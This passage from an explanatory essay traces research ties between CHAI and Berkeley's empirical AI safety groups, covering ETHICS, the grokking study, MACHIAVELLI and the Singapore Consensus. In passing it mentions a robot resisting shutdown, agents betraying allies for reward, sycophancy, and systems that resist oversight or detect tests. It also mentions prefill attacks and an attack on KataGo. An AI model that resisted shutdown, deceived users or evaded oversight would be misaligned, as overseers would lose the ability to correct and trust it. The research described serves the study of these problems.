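Russell and Song have signed policy papers together, and members of the two programmes have also done technical research together, though the affiliations printed on the papers tend not to show this. Andrew Critch, who has been a research scientist at CHAI, and Lawrence Chan, who was a CHAI graduate student, each wrote a paper with Steinhardt, and their affiliation on these papers is just UC Berkeley.

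### Learning moral judgements from text

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset called ETHICS and used it to test whether language models can predict ordinary moral judgements. Its co-authors Hendrycks, Song, Steinhardt and Critch were all at Berkeley. Collin Burns, who later led the work on Contrast-Consistent Search, was at Columbia, and the other two co-authors were at the University of Chicago and Microsoft.

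Paid workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of the scenarios. Other workers relabelled them, and the team threw out those on which people disagreed. For longer stories, the team used posts from an online forum where readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong, and kept only those with at least 95 per cent agreement. This produced more than 130,000 examples in five categories. The table gives the scores of ALBERT-xxlarge, which had the best average of the models the team tested. The hard test contains fewer examples that a model could get right from superficial cues.

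| Category | What the model has to judge | Guessing | Ordinary test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for treating someone differently, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | 6.3% | 59.9% | 38.2% |
| Deontology (duties) | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a supposed duty of a role, is reasonable | 6.3% | 64.1% | 37.2% |
| Virtue ethics | Which character traits someone's behaviour shows | 8.2% | 64.1% | 37.8% |
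| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant | 50.0% | 81.9% | 67.4% |
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator clearly did something wrong | 50.0% | 85.1% | 59.0% |
| Average | | 24.2% | 71.0% | 47.9% |

The first three scores are lower than the models' accuracy on single examples, because a model gets credit only if it judges every example in a related group correctly. Justice examples come in groups of four, so if a model's mistakes were independent, a score of 59.9 per cent would mean it judged about 88 per cent of single examples correctly.

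For the utilitarian task, the model learned a function U that gives each situation a single number. Training made the difference between two numbers predict which situation people would find more pleasant:

P(s₁ is more pleasant than s₂) = σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂))

Here σ again converts any number into a probability. Developers train the reward models used in RLHF in much the same way. One model, RoBERTa-large, gave winning $100,000 a value of 15.2 and winning $101,101 a value of 11.5. By the formula, these values imply a 98 per cent probability that people would prefer the smaller prize. The model also rated the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than a severe car accident. These models are long out of date, but they show how a learned value function can rank most pairs correctly and still contain mistakes that a powerful optimiser could exploit.

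Hendrycks and colleagues had CHAI's concerns in mind. They mentioned Russell's example of a robot that stops people from switching it off because that would keep it from fetching coffee, and hoped that a reliable model of human values might one day prevent such behaviour. But they chose to teach models values from labelled text instead of using inverse reinforcement learning, which they thought had been limited to narrow tasks such as controlling a robot's movements.

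This choice avoids the problem that Steinhardt and Evans illustrated with Bob, a smoker whose behaviour suggests that he values smoking. People who read his story can say whether it would be wrong to offer him cigarettes, so the algorithm doesn't need a theory of how Bob's cravings affect his choices.

However, the readers' answer reflects what people in general approve of, and Bob may want something else. In the utilitarian task, workers ranked situations from the viewpoint of a typical American, whereas an assistance game concerns the preferences of the person the machine is helping. If Bob hates parties, a model trained on ETHICS might still predict that he would enjoy one. Even moral judgements vary between places. Indian workers agreed with 93.9 per cent of the commonsense labels.

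The team also discarded examples that people disagreed about, which are the cases where a machine most needs to be uncertain. They separately collected about 1,000 contentious stories to check whether the models were less confident about these than about clear ones. RoBERTa-large was less confident about a random contentious story than a random clear one 69 per cent of the time, compared with 56 and 58 per cent for two other models and 50 per cent for guessing. A machine that used this kind of confidence to decide when to consult people would often fail to consult them when it should.

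### How a small network learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied grokking, a network's sudden jump from memorising training examples to getting new ones right. Grokking is one of Steinhardt's examples of a broken trend, and the team wanted to know what happens inside the network before the jump.

They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 30 is 130, so the answer is 17. The training data contained about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of those right, but became accurate on the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data.

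The network had learned to add by rotation, much as a clock hand does. It represents each number as an angle. On a dial with 113 marks, turning 100 marks and then 30 more takes the hand once round and on to 17. The network then scores every possible answer c by how well it matches the final position:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each k is a frequency, the number of times the hand goes round the dial as the represented number runs from 0 to 113. With k = 1 alone, the correct answer 17 would score 1 and the wrong answer 18 would score 0.998, which is too close to be useful. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows how they separate the candidates, assuming for simplicity that the network gives all five equal weight.

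| Candidate answer to 100 + 30 | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 20 | −0.69 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | −0.73 | 1.08 |

A wrong answer can do well on some frequencies, but only the correct one gets the full score on all of them.

Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation by changing the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output made its predictions much worse, while keeping only those five cut its error measure by 70 per cent. The team also replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with simple formulas, and accuracy didn't change. These results support the explanation much more strongly than a probe could, because the team predicted the effect of each intervention from a complete account of how the network works.

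They then used the five frequencies to look back over training. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually built the rotation method, although its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. That accuracy then rose suddenly as the network discarded what it had memorised. Training penalised large weights, and the rotation method needs smaller weights than memorisation does.

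This offers some hope of the continuous monitoring that Steinhardt admired in Fermi's reactor. But the team identified the five frequencies by studying the finished network, so someone watching the first training run would not have known what to measure. Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict when a sudden change will happen, and that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a single simple task.

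Later research shows how easily such an analysis can go wrong. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), different training settings can produce different mechanisms for the same addition task. Networks that learn to multiply had seemed to use a mixture of all the frequencies, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes that appearance to the researchers' choice of mathematical tool. When analyzed with a tool suited to multiplication, the networks turn out to convert the problem into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms.

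For the grokking paper, Neel Nanda, then an independent researcher, worked out the algorithm. Chan did much of the writing and tested whether the result held for other networks, and Steinhardt suggested looking for measures of progress. The paper shows that a CHAI student could work on interpretability with the leader of an empirical group without any reference to assistance games, and it did not bring CHAI's theory into Steinhardt's research.

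### Text games that record harm

A model might correctly predict that people consider a lie wrong and tell it anyway. ETHICS can't detect this, because it tests only the model's predictions. In 2023, Alexander Pan, Hendrycks, Scott Emmons and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text games that measures an agent's reward separately from its harmful behaviour. Emmons was a doctoral student at CHAI, and Hendrycks had already left Berkeley.

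For instance, a player might win a game by betraying an ally. A single score would count this as success, but with two scores researchers can see both the win and the betrayal. Pan's earlier experiments with Steinhardt compared a faulty reward with a "true" one, and this design extends that approach to situations described in words. It also shares their main limitation, which is that the researchers decide in advance what counts as harm, so the agent doesn't have to work out what anyone wants.

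### FAR.AI and CHAI's workshop

Adam Gleave's career connects the two programmes more closely than any of these papers. He was a member of CHAI while doing his doctorate under Russell, according to the Foresight Institute's *Adam Gleave*. In 2018, he and three colleagues wrote "Active Inverse Reward Design", which extended CHAI's method for interpreting a badly written reward. He then co-founded FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, which Russell's 2023 report lists among the places CHAI's new graduates went.

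According to his FAR.AI biography, *Adam Gleave*, Gleave moved from value learning and robustness to finding hidden or deceptive behaviour in frontier models. The attack on KataGo came between these two stages. He co-wrote a paper on attacking open models by supplying the first words of the model's reply. FAR.AI's researchers have also published with Steinhardt on reading a language model's developing prediction from its intermediate layers. Nanda and colleagues thank Gleave for substantial help editing the grokking paper.

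Gleave stayed involved with CHAI and helped to organise its annual workshop in 2022 and 2023. CHAI invited about 250 people to the tenth workshop, in June 2026, and listed 15 subjects for posters. One subject covered both assistance games and human–AI collaboration. Others included safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and the limitations of modern AI systems. Anyone whose poster was accepted was guaranteed a place, so researchers who knew little about CHAI's theory could attend.

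CHAI says on its publications page that collaborations are key to bringing its perspectives into mainstream AI research. The workshop could serve that purpose, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it does because participants follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets them repeat what they heard without revealing who said it.

### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Russell and Song both sat on the eight-member committee that wrote the first draft of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The contributors who commented on it included Steinhardt for Transluce, Hendrycks for xAI, Gleave for FAR.AI and Mark Nitzberg for CHAI.

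The document divides research into assessing risks, developing safe systems, and controlling systems in use. Its section on development follows the ordinary engineering steps of specifying what a system should do, building it, and verifying that it meets the specification. CHAI's ideas appear mainly under specification, where the document recommends assistance games as a way for systems to learn goals that users have not fully stated. Robustness testing and interpretability appear under verification.

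This arrangement has a role for both programmes, but it conflicts with Russell's broader claim that assistance games are a new foundation for AI. The *Consensus* treats them as one method for one stage of the work. The *Consensus* also says that current methods of proof can't provide strong assurance about how frontier systems will behave. Russell hoped strict rules would push companies to close that gap.

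Russell and Song again served on the steering committee for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Hendrycks, Gleave and Nitzberg are listed as contributors, but Steinhardt is not. The new edition emphasises three problems that have become more urgent: growing misuse, capable models that anyone can download and modify, and systems that resist oversight or detect when they are being tested. These are failures of existing systems, so the changes bring the document closer to the empirical groups' agenda.

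The 2026 edition still recommends assistance games but warns that a user's true goals may be unclear if her preferences are incomplete or if she forms them while using the system. For example, someone with no settled career preference might ask an assistant to help her choose a career. If the assistant's questions influence the preference she forms, there was no fixed preference for it to discover. The 2025 edition noted that people's preferences change and conflict, but it did not apply the point to assistance games directly. The work that the 2026 edition cites on this problem includes a 2024 paper by Micah Carroll, who was a graduate student at CHAI, and colleagues.

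The *Consensus* lists research priorities but doesn't specify how much money each should get, so Russell and Song could both support it while disagreeing about which research matters most.

### How CHAI's subjects have changed

CHAI has moved towards experiments on language models while continuing to study its earlier subjects. The table is a rough guide, since many subjects continued from one period to the next.

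| Period | Prominent subjects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | Assistance games, shutdown and badly written rewards | *The Off-Switch Game*; *Inverse Reward Design* |
| 2018–2020 | Learning from people who make mistakes | *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* |
| 2021–2023 | Recommender systems, cooperation between agents, and attacks on trained systems | The attack on KataGo |
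| 2024–2026 | Language models, asking for help, and larger assistance games | *When Your AIs Deceive You*; *AssistanceZero* |

Some of the shift began before ChatGPT, as Russell's 2022 list of topics shows. CHAI's *2020 Progress Report* (2020) describes the centre's work in nearly the same words as that list. Language models were still rare in the centre's publications. In the 2023 report, only one paper mentions them in its title. That working paper, by Chan and others, found that language models predict the next word better than people do.

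CHAI's later work includes a paper on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Henry Papadatos, a visiting student, and Rachel Freedman of CHAI reduced sycophancy by adding a penalty based on a linear probe, a tool researchers more often use for interpretability. Others at CHAI have studied how to combine feedback from people who disagree and how to define political neutrality for AI systems.

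Some of this work takes up CHAI's older concern with deference in a simpler form. Tu Trinh, Ben Plaut and colleagues tested whether an agent can avoid pursuing the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation by asking a mentor for help when it is uncertain. They concluded that this mostly works, although current methods have substantial weaknesses. A related benchmark tests when an agent should act alone and when it should hand control to an expert. The practical aim is close to that of the off-switch game, but an agent can learn when to ask without holding a probability distribution over what people want. It could also fail to ask because it is confident about the wrong goal.

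### Whether value uncertainty has spread

The empirical groups discuss value uncertainty in their agendas much more than they use it in experiments. In ETHICS the model learns one value function, and in Pan's experiments the agent pursues one fixed reward. The test with contentious stories comes closest to CHAI's idea, but it measures a model's uncertainty about other people's moral verdicts and doesn't require the model to decide what to do about that uncertainty.

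The groups may not have needed the idea for the questions they were asking. An agent working on CyberGym has a goal that a computer can check, and uncertainty about what people want would not help it crash a program. The idea would be more useful in research on assistants that serve many different users, but CHAI has done most of those experiments itself.

Methods have moved more easily from the empirical groups to CHAI than the other way. CHAI's researchers now use benchmarks, probes and deliberate attacks, and Laidlaw and colleagues tested their theorem about reward hacking in Pan and Steinhardt's simulators. Researchers, like companies, can adopt a benchmark much more easily than an assistance game. Shared students and a common campus probably helped, though CHAI might have adopted these methods anyway, since most of machine learning uses them.

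The joint publications of 2025 and 2026, including both editions of the *Singapore Consensus*, are mostly about what others should do. Neither edition reports a new experiment. An obvious joint experiment would test whether training a language model in an assistance game makes it less likely to deceive its users. CHAI has a method for training such a model, and Steinhardt's colleagues at Transluce have tools for examining what it learned.
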